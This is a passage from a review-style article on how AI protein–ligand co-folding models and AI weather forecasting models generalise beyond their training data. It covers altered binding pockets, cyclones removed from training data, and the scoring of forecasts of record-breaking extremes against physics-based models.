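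They repeated these changes on seven residues of MEK1, an enzyme whose complex with a drug-like molecule was not in the models' training data. In other tests, they altered the ligand instead of the protein. They added up to six methyl groups to glucose, which blocks the hydrogen bonds that hold it in place, and replaced ATP's negative phosphates with one to three positively charged groups.

| Change | AlphaFold 3 | RoseTTAFold All-Atom | Chai-1 | Boltz-1 |
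|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDK2, glycine | Same pose, less exact | Same pose | Almost no change | Phosphates moved slightly |
| CDK2, phenylalanine | Moved, but still drawn to the pocket | Stayed in the pocket | Stayed in the pocket | Moved, but still drawn to the pocket |
| CDK2, dissimilar residues | Stayed in the pocket | Stayed in the pocket | Stayed in the pocket | Stayed in the pocket |
| MEK1, all three changes | Close to original pose | Wrong even before the changes | Close to original pose | Close to original pose |
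| Glucose with methyl groups | Moved out gradually | Moved out gradually | Left after the first | Stayed close to the pocket |
| ATP made positive | Partly moved out by the third group | Little or no change | Little or no change | Partly moved out by the third group |

Several of the predictions for altered pockets had atoms overlapping, which is physically impossible.

Masters and colleagues then applied the three pocket changes to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on each. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, it placed 78% of ligands correctly in the unaltered proteins. After the changes, 42% to 52% were still in the original pose. AlphaFold 3 therefore kept roughly 55–65% of its correct poses, so its predictions depend at least partly on the pocket.

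No laboratory made these altered proteins, so Masters and colleagues checked whether binding should fail by simulating the movements of atoms in CDK2 and the glucose-binding enzyme. In the simulations, ATP was bound to normal CDK2 61% of the time, to the glycine version 42% of the time, and never to the versions with phenylalanine or dissimilar residues. The glycine test is therefore much weaker evidence than the other two, since a predictor that leaves ATP in the emptied pocket may be roughly right.

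Masters and colleagues praise Chai-1 for moving glucose out after one methyl group was added, but in their simulation that molecule stayed bound 81% of the time. The figure dropped to 6% only after a second methyl group was added. The models that left glucose in place after the first methyl group were therefore probably closer to the truth.

### Why the ligand stays

Masters and colleagues offer the same explanation that applies to point mutations. Changing 11 residues leaves the rest of the protein intact, so a database search is likely to return the same relatives and known structures, many of which may have a ligand in that pocket.

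Dependence on alignments can't fully explain this behavior in every model, since Morehead and Cheng (2024) found that some co-folding models depend heavily on their alignments while others do not. It also doesn't explain why a model would keep the original pose in an unmodified pocket when the ligand has been heavily altered. Memorized complexes are another possible cause, but AlphaFold 3's sensitivity to the pocket changes was unrelated to the number of relevant examples in its training data. The MEK1 case shows that a model can behave this way on a complex it was not trained on.

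### Accuracy and similarity to the training data

*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix, an open model similar to AlphaFold 3, on natural inputs rather than artificially altered pockets. Its benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 high-quality experimental structures of protein–ligand complexes released after the training data cutoff.

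A complex released later can still resemble the training data, because laboratories keep studying the same proteins with similar molecules. The researchers therefore scored each complex from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the training data. The score combines how well the ligand's shape and pose overlap with those of a known ligand and how much of the surrounding pocket the two complexes share. Both matter because either the ligand or the pocket can be new while the other is familiar.

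Protein-ligand cofolding models became significantly less accurate as complexes became less similar to the training data, according to a review of the preprint *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2025). The researchers conclude that the models largely memorize poses. According to the preprint's abstract on the review site PREreview, the problem was worst for ligands that appeared in only one pocket in the training data. The models did somewhat better with cofactors, helper molecules that bind to many different proteins.

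The distribution of scores shows why a single average would hide this. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a public version of the test, has 2,073 complexes:

| Similarity to training data | Complexes |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 76 |
| 20–30 | 106 |
| 30–40 | 149 |
| 40–50 | 272 |
| 50–60 | 301 |
| 60–70 | 364 |
| 70–80 | 328 |
| 80–100 | 477 |

More than half of the complexes score above 60. A model that failed on every complex scoring below 30 would lose less than nine percentage points overall. MEK1, the supposedly unseen case in the pocket test, scores 46, so hundreds of these complexes are less familiar than MEK1.

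A fall in accuracy may reflect memorization, but unusual complexes may also be harder for other reasons. Comparing co-folding models with a physics-based program within each similarity band would help separate these explanations and show users where to switch methods. Morehead and Cheng found that co-folding models generally beat conventional docking programs, which fit a ligand into a given protein structure, although AlphaFold 3 still had difficulty predicting new kinds of pose.

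### Newer models and new ligands

*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* reports a more encouraging result. It tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 on ligands of Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein, using structures determined after the models' training cutoffs. Each model placed more than half the ligands within 2 Å. Reviewers of a later version, *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes*, note that some of the compounds were absent from the training data.

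These results are good evidence that the models can place new molecules, but they cover only one protein, Mac1, so they show little about unfamiliar pockets. The models also failed to capture rare changes in Mac1's shape, although they sometimes still placed the ligand correctly.

Developers have had more success making predictions look physically reasonable. *Integrating Machine Learning into Free Energy Perturbation Workflows* reports that Boltz-1x, a revised version of Boltz-1, produces more plausible molecular geometry, which should reduce errors such as overlapping atoms. Better geometry would not necessarily stop a model from placing a ligand in a pocket where it no longer binds, and Boltz-2's results suggest that a newer model can retain the older one's insensitivity to point mutations.

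### Have the models failed to learn physics?

Masters and colleagues conclude that co-folding models do not work as robust physics-based systems. Their results support this, but not the stronger claim that the models have learned no physics, because several predictions changed in sensible directions. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved ATP partly out of the pocket once the ATP carried enough positive charge. When the pocket's residues were replaced with dissimilar ones, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 stacked a flat part of ATP against a new flat residue, which is a favourable contact. A model could have learned that like charges repel and still give more weight to the fact that related proteins bind ATP there.

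That weighting usually works for natural proteins. Evolution rarely replaces 11 pocket residues at once while leaving the rest of a protein unchanged, so a model can predict natural complexes well without handling such a case. The pocket test measures something close to worst-case performance, and its failure rates are not an estimate of how often a biologist will get a wrong pose.

Some less extreme changes are common in practice. A single mutation in a binding site can make a virus or tumour resistant to a drug, and drug chemists routinely add a methyl group or change a charge to see whether binding improves. For this work, the glucose and ATP tests are more relevant than the rebuilt pockets, even though they cover only two ligands. Masters and colleagues recommend checking important predictions with simulations or experiments. Their simulations detected failures of binding that the co-folding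 models missed, but simulating a complex takes far more computing than predicting it, so it is more practical for a shortlist of molecules than for a whole library.

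## Weather models tested on storms left out of their training

Some AI weather models need little enough compute that researchers can retrain them with selected examples left out, which would take a great deal of compute for AlphaFold. When researchers removed the strongest tropical cyclones from one model's training data, the model could no longer forecast them, although it did better when the data included similar storms in another ocean.

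### Two ways to step the atmosphere forward

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and stores the pressure, temperature, wind and humidity in each. It uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how those values change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until the end of the forecast. For processes smaller than a box, such as individual clouds, it uses approximate formulas. The equations apply to a storm of any strength, although the approximate formulas may be less accurate for an unusual one.

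FourCastNet, an AI model from Nvidia, also works on a grid, but it learns each step from examples. If x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, described by 20 variables, the model calculates

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

where M is a neural network and θ stands for its adjustable numbers. Training changes θ to bring the output closer to the state that ERA5 contains for six hours later. To forecast further ahead, FourCastNet takes its own output as the next input, so a five-day forecast needs 20 steps.

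A trained AI weather model doesn't solve physics equations. This makes it 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based model, but its forecasts of strong cyclones depend on what it learned from the ERA5 dataset. It gets some physics indirectly, because ERA5 comes from a physics-based model with adjustments to fit observations.

### Five versions of the training data

A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed Category 3 to 5 storms from the training data of the weather model FourCastNet, so that Category 5 cyclones, the strongest class, would be gray swans for it.

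The researchers measured a storm's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level, in hectopascals (hPa). Normal pressure is about 1,013 hPa, and a lower value at the centre means a stronger storm. In ERA5, 988 hPa roughly marks the start of Category 3. Each training sample is a snapshot of the whole world's weather, so removing one also removes ordinary weather elsewhere. To check whether losing data alone did any harm, they made another training set of the same size by removing snapshots at random.

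| Training set | Snapshots removed from the 1979–2015 data |
|---|---|
| All data | None |
| Random removal | 25%, none of them with a strong tropical cyclone |
| No strong cyclones | 25%, including all with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics |
| No strong Western Pacific cyclones | Those with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | Those with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

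Western Pacific storms accounted for about 51% of the removals in the third row, and North Atlantic storms for about 9%. The researchers trained five models on each set, starting from different random values of θ, for 25 models in all. Training each model took about a week on four Nvidia A100 processors.

The test covered 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, the study's threshold for Category 5. More than 20 Category 5 storms occurred in those years, but some appear weaker in ERA5 than they were. For each training set, five models forecast every storm from 51 slightly different starting states, giving 255 forecasts per storm.

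### Hurricane Lee

In September 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. In ERA5, its pressure fell to about 960 hPa, as Sun and colleagues note in an article for SIAM News. The models trained on all the data and those trained with data removed at random predicted the rapid strengthening fairly well, though about a day late. Almost all their forecasts showed the pressure falling below 970 hPa.

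The models trained without strong cyclones did much worse. All 255 of their forecasts showed Lee weakening at first, then strengthening very slowly. The predicted pressure never fell below 980 hPa over five days, so the models predicted a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecasts started a day before a cyclone reached 988 hPa, these models had some skill on the first day. The predicted strengthening then slowed sharply near 988 hPa, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecasts started a day after the cyclone passed 988 hPa, the models weakened it, moving it back towards the pressures in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

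The models trained with a random 25% of the data removed did about as well as those trained on all of it, so the smaller amount of data cannot explain the failure. Both groups also tended to underestimate the strength of Category 5 storms, a common fault in AI weather models.

Removing the storms this way may have made the test somewhat harder than a natural gap in the record would. FourCastNet's training compares each snapshot with the next two, so the researchers also had to remove the two snapshots before each drop below 988 hPa. No cyclone in the remaining snapshots therefore fell below 988 hPa within the next 12 hours, and the models could have learned that cyclones level off at about that pressure. They would probably learn this less strongly from a natural record, because it contains few storms near its maximum intensity.

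### Why the usual scores missed the problem

The models trained without strong cyclones matched the others on ordinary weather and on Category 1 and 2 storms. One standard measure of forecast accuracy is root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Another is the anomaly correlation coefficient, which measures how well the forecast departures from normal weather match the real ones. Both average over large areas, so even a very large error in a cyclone's core, which covers a tiny part of the globe, hardly changes them.

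Forecasts of the storms' paths were also about as good as those from the models trained on all the data. A cyclone's path depends largely on the broad winds around it, which are common even when the cyclone is exceptional. Its strength depends much more on what happens near its centre.

*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested Pangu-Weather, another AI model, on cyclones from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted storm paths better than physics-based models overall, but worse when a storm made an unusual, sudden turn, as Typhoon Khanun did in 2023.

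A forecaster using the models trained without strong cyclones would have had no warning that their forecasts for Lee were wrong. A Category 3 hurricane is a plausible forecast, and running more forecasts would not have helped, because all 255 predicted a far weaker storm than Lee became. Differences between forecasts can reveal uncertainty about the starting conditions or variation between training runs, but these models all had the same gap in their training data. An undetected error like this is dangerous because people might not evacuate.

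### Storms in other oceans and at other latitudes

Removing strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data hurt forecasts much less than removing them in all basins. The models trained without strong Western Pacific storms predicted that every Category 5 storm tested there would strengthen, and for many of them predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms, they did about as well as the models trained on all the data. The models trained without strong North Atlantic storms also did much better in that basin than the models trained without any strong cyclones.

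Sun and colleagues found this surprising because FourCastNet's inputs indirectly reveal location, so the model could have learned separate rules for each ocean. Instead, it seems to have learned something about cyclones that applies across oceans. The remaining shortfall may reflect the smaller number of strong storms in the training data. The result also makes the levelling-off explanation less likely to account for everything, because these models had the same cutoff in the test basin and still forecast storms that exceeded it.

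Strong mid-latitude storms did not help in the same way. The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms with pressures below 988 hPa between 40 and 60 degrees north, so the models had been trained on pressures that low. But mid-latitude storms grow from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. The wind patterns also differ, with a tropical cyclone's strongest winds near its centre.

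In the data, tropical winds increase markedly as pressure falls below 1,000 hPa. In the mid-latitudes the link is much weaker, and low pressure often comes with light winds. A Category 5 cyclone was therefore an unfamiliar combination of pressure and wind speed, even if each value had appeared separately in a model's training data. A house of 190 square metres with only one room poses the same problem, since its size and its number of rooms can each be familiar while the combination is not.

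### Do the forecast winds match the pressure?

Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, winds circling a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy the gradient-wind balance:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f · V

Here r is the distance from the storm's centre, and V is the speed of the wind around it. Z is the height at which the air reaches a chosen pressure, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation at the storm's latitude. The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, which balances the outward centrifugal effect, V²/r, and the effect of the Earth's rotation, f · V.

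For example, a wind of 50 metres per second at 50 km from the centre, at a latitude of about 20 degrees, has a centrifugal term of 0.05 metres per second squared and a rotation term of 0.0025. To balance them, Z must rise by about 5.4 metres for every kilometre away from the centre. If a forecast has the same wind but a much gentler slope in Z, its wind and pressure are inconsistent.

Sun and colleagues compared the wind FourCastNet forecast with the wind implied by its forecast heights. In ERA5 the two winds agreed at all distances from the storm's centre. In FourCastNet's forecasts they disagreed within about 200 km of the centre. The implied wind peaked at roughly the right speed but too far from the centre.

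The models trained on all the data had this fault about as badly as those trained without strong cyclones, yet they forecast Category 5 storms much better, so the fault probably does not explain why the others failed. FourCastNet can also forecast a cyclone's strength fairly well without reproducing a basic physical relationship that was present throughout its training data. Adding the equation for that relationship to the training objective might make the winds more consistent, but there is little reason to expect it to make up for the strong storms missing from the training data.

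Adding examples to the training data looks more promising. A physics-based model can simulate storms stronger than any on record, and developers can then train an AI model on them. Hassanzadeh's *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events* reports that a few simulated events can be enough, and GlobeNewswire's *Can AI Accurately Predict Weather?* (2026) puts the number as low as five. These are the researchers' own claims, made in a conference abstract and a press release.

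### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

The results across ocean basins suggest that an AI model might forecast an event new to one region if similar events have happened elsewhere. This is called translocation, while forecasting an event by generalizing from weaker ones is called extrapolation. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) looked for both in forecasts of the storm that flooded Dubai on April 16, 2024.

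They compared three AI models: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and FuXi from researchers in China. The table gives the peak rainfall over 12 hours, averaged over a 100 by 100 km area around the city.

| Source | Peak 12-hour rainfall |
|---|---|
| Highest in the region's training data | 33 mm |
| ERA5, April 2024 | 60 mm |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | Over 40 mm |
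| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | Over 50 mm |
| AIFS, 5 days ahead | Over 50 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | About 25 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 mm |

AIFS did about as well as GraphCast seven to eight days ahead. All three models predicted the timing to within about 12 hours five days ahead, but FuXi greatly underestimated the rain.

FuXi's day-ahead forecast exceeded the local record, so the problem was probably not that the storm was unprecedented. AI models tend to smooth out small, sharp features, partly because of how training penalises errors. A model that forecasts a heavy downpour slightly in the wrong place is penalised twice, for the rain it missed and for the rain that did not fall, so spreading the rain out is safer. FuXi is also trained on forecasts up to 13 days ahead, when small features are largely unpredictable, which encourages more smoothing.

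Physics-based forecasting also did well. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report that the European Centre's ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, indicated extreme rainfall ten days ahead. The Centre's AI model, AIFS, indicated it one to two days later and forecast a much smoother rainfall pattern. The Dubai case therefore shows that AI models can forecast a local record, but not that they do so better than physics-based models.

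### The evidence for translocation

The storm was less unusual compared with storms over a wider area. Many mid-latitude storms of the same type had brought as much rain or more to other places between 20 and 50 degrees north. The largest such total in the training data was 126 mm in 12 hours.

To test whether those storms mattered, Sun and colleagues trained the finished GraphCast model further on altered data. They capped rainfall at 30 mm per 12 hours in similar storms outside the Dubai area and left Dubai's own record unchanged. GraphCast's forecast for April 2024 then fell to slightly above 30 mm. The cap should have made little difference if the model had extrapolated from Dubai's weaker storms. It still predicted the right circulation, and its global accuracy over 72 test dates hardly changed.

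This is good evidence that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depends on what it learned from distant storms, but weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate. Besides removing heavy rain from the training data, the cap added false examples in which strong flows of moist air produced only 30 mm. Any model that applies similar rules everywhere might then forecast too little rain in Dubai. Training GraphCast from scratch without the heavy storms would be a fairer test, but the researchers considered it too expensive.

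The researchers also traced which parts of the world affect a six-hour forecast of Dubai's rain. GraphCast used some information from all over the globe, and AIFS used a wide band of latitudes. As the researchers partly acknowledge, this adds little evidence that the models learn from distant storms during training, because using distant weather in one forecast is a different process.

GraphCast's forecasts of heavier rain give another reason to doubt that it extrapolates. For the five wettest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023, which brought about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm. The observed totals were below the training maximum, so GraphCast underpredicted even amounts within its training range. Smoothing probably accounts for part of the shortfall.

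### How far the results extend

The researchers chose FourCastNet, an older model, because its training code was public and it took much less compute to train than its successors. They expect newer models to fail in the same way because those also learn each step from past weather. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has repeated the cyclone experiment on a newer design. The Dubai study used newer models, but it fine-tuned only GraphCast and examined only one unprecedented event in depth.

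The cyclone experiment also did not run a physics-based model on the same 20 storms, so it shows that FourCastNet fails to extrapolate but not how much better a physics-based model would have done. Other evaluations test newer models on many more real events, including record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and 178 cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), but they do not control what the models trained on.

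Weather agencies' AI models have Category 5 cyclones in their training data, as FourCastNet normally does. The experiment therefore raises concern about how these models would forecast cyclones stronger than any in ERA5, in any ocean. It raises less concern about a storm that is new to one coast if similar storms have struck elsewhere.

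## Whether AI forecasts fail on record-breaking weather

Removing storms from a model's training data creates a gap on purpose, but gaps also arise naturally when the weather breaks a record after the data end. In April 2026, researchers reported that AI models did worse than a physics-based model on thousands of such records. Several papers from October 2026 question how to interpret that result, and two of them find that newer AI models beat the leading physics-based ensemble on record heat.

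### Records set after the training data ended

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. All four are deterministic, meaning that each produces a single forecast.

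The researchers divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any value beyond one of these limits in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. A cell could therefore set a heat record in January without being hot by summer standards.

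In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one grid cell at one time, so a single large heatwave can produce thousands of them. The limits also stayed fixed, so a cell could break the same record repeatedly.

Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better. But on record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost all lead times. Its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days and shrank beyond five days. The results for 2018 were similar.

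The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. They predicted temperatures too low for heat records and too high for cold ones, and predicted too few records overall. HRES underestimated heat and wind records only slightly, and its error on cold records barely changed with the margin. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*).

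### Why an average looks too mild

Deterministic AI weather models usually learn by minimising squared error or a similar measure. Let Y be tomorrow's temperature, which is uncertain, and let μ be its average over all the outcomes that today's weather allows. The expected squared error of a forecast x is

E[(x − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (x − μ)²

The first term is the unavoidable uncertainty. The second is smallest when x equals μ, so training pushes the model towards predicting the average outcome. Training doesn't push it to predict 42 °C if that temperature is possible but unlikely.

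This forecast is sensible, but it looks bad if someone later examines only the extreme outcomes. Suppose the temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The best single forecast is 38 °C. About 16% of such days break the record, and those days average about 41 °C, so the forecast looks about 3 °C too cold when judged on them alone.

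The apparent error grows if the selection becomes stricter:

| Outcomes included | Share of days | Average outcome | Apparent error of the 38 °C forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40 °C | 15.9% | 41.1 °C | −3.1 °C |
| Above 41 °C | 6.7% | 41.9 °C | −3.9 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 2.3% | 42.7 °C | −4.7 °C |
| Above 43 °C | 0.6% | 43.6 °C | −5.6 °C |

The error increases by a little under a degree for each extra degree, much like the near-linear pattern Zhang and colleagues found, even though nothing in the example caps the forecast. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that, for a correct average forecast, raising the threshold never reduces the apparent shortfall. The paper adds that real data mix many places and weather situations, so the pattern may be less regular.

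Judging forecasts only on cases selected by outcome also rewards exaggeration. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), by Lerch and colleagues, points out that "always predicting calamity" becomes a good strategy if people check forecasts only after a calamity, because no one counts the false alarms. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same problem in a shop that reviews its sales forecasts only on days when the strawberries sell out.

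Selection explains why a good average forecast would look too mild, but it does not by itself explain why HRES did better. If HRES were a random draw from the distribution in the example, it would also average 38 °C on the days when the record fell. Its squared errors would be larger than those of the average forecast, because a random draw adds its own scatter. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. It may have contained better information about extremes or predicted them too often. The data used to score the forecasts may also have favoured it.

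### How much of the result survives

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the selection problem. In one check, they selected cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. This removes the bias in the example, because days with a correct average forecast of 41 °C do average 41 °C. The check should even put a single physics-based run at a disadvantage, because such a run will sometimes reach 41 °C by chance. HRES still had smaller errors, although far fewer cases remained.

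They also shifted all the forecasts towards or away from extremes by varying amounts and compared the numbers of missed records and false alarms. If the AI forecasts had merely been too mild, a suitable shift should have corrected them. HRES still had the better trade-off between the two, which is evidence that its advantage didn't come only from predicting extremes more often.

The operational version of GraphCast had received extra training on data from 2016 to 2021, which include both test years. It still underestimated the 2020 records, and underestimated them by more when they were broken by a wider margin. Extrapolation beyond the training data therefore cannot be the only cause of those errors, though a few years of extra training may be too little to learn about rare events.

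Temperature scores depend heavily on the reference data, such as ERA5 or the European Centre's operational analysis, which is the estimate of current weather from which each HRES forecast starts. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against the operational analysis. When they tested the operational AI models, they scored all the forecasts against the operational analysis, and HRES still outperformed the AI models.

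Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model against both references. The table gives the root mean square errors of two-day forecasts for records identified in ERA5.

| Model | Heat, scored against ERA5 | Heat, scored against operational analysis | Wind, scored against ERA5 | Wind, scored against operational analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
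| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For the same forecasts of the same heat records, HRES ranks last when measured against ERA5 and first against its own reference. The AI models in this table do better against ERA5 because they were trained on it and started their forecasts from it. The wind result depends less on the choice of reference, since HRES leads against both. But in cases selected because both the AI models and HRES predicted a wind record, the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5.

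Zhongwei Zhang, the lead author of the April study, later helped compare the scoring methods in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested HRES and three operational AI models on 2022, which was outside all the AI models' training data, and judged all four against the same reference. HRES tended to do best on scores that counted only the records that occurred, while the AI models generally did better on scores that also counted false alarms. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records, and those of HRES were mostly false alarms.

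Scoring forecasts only on observed records ignores false alarms, while one of the alternative scores penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, which favours cautious forecasts. Most of the differences came from miscalibration, meaning that forecasts were systematically too mild or too extreme. A statistical correction might remove much of that.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) tested such a correction on forecasts for 2020. The researchers converted each single forecast into a set of probabilities, using the outcomes that had followed similar forecasts. After the correction, GraphCast and FuXi gave more informative forecasts of extremes than HRES in most settings, including at record thresholds. But the researchers based the correction on the same outcomes they used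 to score the forecasts, so the result shows how much useful information the forecasts contained. A forecaster who had to correct them before knowing the outcomes would probably do somewhat worse.

### Scoring a range of outcomes

An ensemble can forecast a range of outcomes instead of a single average. Its members can spread around 38 °C, and the share above 40 °C gives the probability of a record. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher who was not involved in the April study, told Tandon that the models it tested belong to an "older generation" and that newer AI models produce probabilities.

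The Brier score measures how good such a probability is. If the forecast gives a record the probability p, the score is

BS = (p − o)²

where o is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. In the example, the correct probability is 0.16, which scores 0.71 on days when the record falls and 0.03 on other days, or about 0.13 on average. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 every day. Exaggeration looks better on the record days alone but does worse overall, and no other constant probability has a better expected score than the correct one.

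The Brier score ignores how far the temperature goes past the record. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers this by adding up the Brier score over every possible temperature z:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, y is the observed temperature, and the last term in the brackets is 1 if y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. The threshold-weighted CRPS starts the sum at the record instead of covering all temperatures. If the record is 40 °C and the temperature reaches 43 °C, the forecast loses points for giving too little probability to temperatures that high and for any probability it puts above 43 °C. If the record stands, any probability above 40 °C counts against the forecast. The average includes every day, so a forecaster cannot gain by always predicting record heat.

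### AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) applied these scores to forecasts of heat over land in 2022. It compared the European Centre's 50-member physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the latter an operational version of the earlier GenCast. It also tested the European ensemble after a standard statistical correction based on its errors in 2018 and 2019, because weather agencies rarely publish raw forecasts. It scored all the forecasts against the operational analysis.

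Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records (lower is better) was 24% lower than the raw European ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. Correcting the European ensemble lowered its score by 14%. The AI ensembles' advantage on the threshold-weighted CRPS was about as large, so they better predicted both whether records would occur and how severe they would be. The advantage varied by region, and WeatherGen's lead on records almost vanished in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes.

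The table shows how often an observed heat record was hotter than every member of an ensemble. It also compares the number of records that occurred with the number implied by the forecast probabilities, which tests calibration for extremes. The counts are for forecasts three days ahead.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Records observed for every 100 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| European, raw | 39–45% | 148 |
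| European, corrected | 9–16% | 72 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 97 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 94–96 |

For about two in five heat records, no member of the raw European ensemble was as hot as the outcome. During the July 2022 heatwave, for example, its members clustered below the temperature London reached, even 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, WeatherGen in particular, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. They did not do better everywhere, and in Brussels they at first predicted temperatures that were too high.

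The first column of figures should carry less weight than the second because it covers only days when a record fell, so an ensemble can score better by predicting too many records. This is partly why the corrected European ensemble did best in that column. The AI ensembles missed few records and also predicted about the right number, which is much better evidence that users can trust their probabilities.

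Wessel and colleagues attribute HRES's success in the April study largely to selection. They report that HRES's forecasts were hotter than the European ensemble's average in more than 80% of record cases. But a forecast drawn at random from the ensemble would be hotter than the average only about half the time, so HRES probably had another advantage, such as its finer grid or its close relation to the reference data.

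Van Velthoven and colleagues, also looking at 2022, compared the European ensemble with four AI ensembles: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. They included cold and wind, and scored the forecasts mainly against ERA5. Two days ahead, the threshold-weighted CRPS (lower is better) of all four AI ensembles was 18–34% lower than the European ensemble's for record heat and 34–41% lower for record cold. Ten days ahead, it was only 2–10% lower for heat and 9–17% lower for cold.

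The researchers tested events further beyond the records by raising each threshold in steps scaled to the local year-to-year variation in monthly extremes. For heat, the AI models' advantage grew as the threshold rose, reaching 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond the record for forecasts made two days ahead. If the models had a cap near the historical record, this advantage should have disappeared.

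That figure is limited evidence of skill in forecasting extreme heat. Only 28 cases in the year exceeded the highest of these thresholds, and several may belong to the same heatwave. Much of the gain also came from days without such extreme heat. The European ensemble's probabilities implied about eight times as many of these extreme heat records as ERA5 contained, so an AI ensemble could score better simply by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the European ensemble's.

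Fewer false alarms are valuable, since people stop heeding warnings after earlier ones prove wrong, but they do not show that a model predicts extraordinary heat well. The evidence for cold is more direct. On cold records at the same depth, WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted CRPS was 0.38 °C, about half the European ensemble's 0.74 °C.

The AI models did worse on wind. Two days ahead, three of the four AI ensembles beat the European ensemble on wind records by 16–19%, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, for winds two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse than the European ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better. WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied about five times as many of these extreme records as occurred, so its good calibration for heat three days ahead does not extend to other variables and longer forecasts.

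### Better cyclone positions, weak winds

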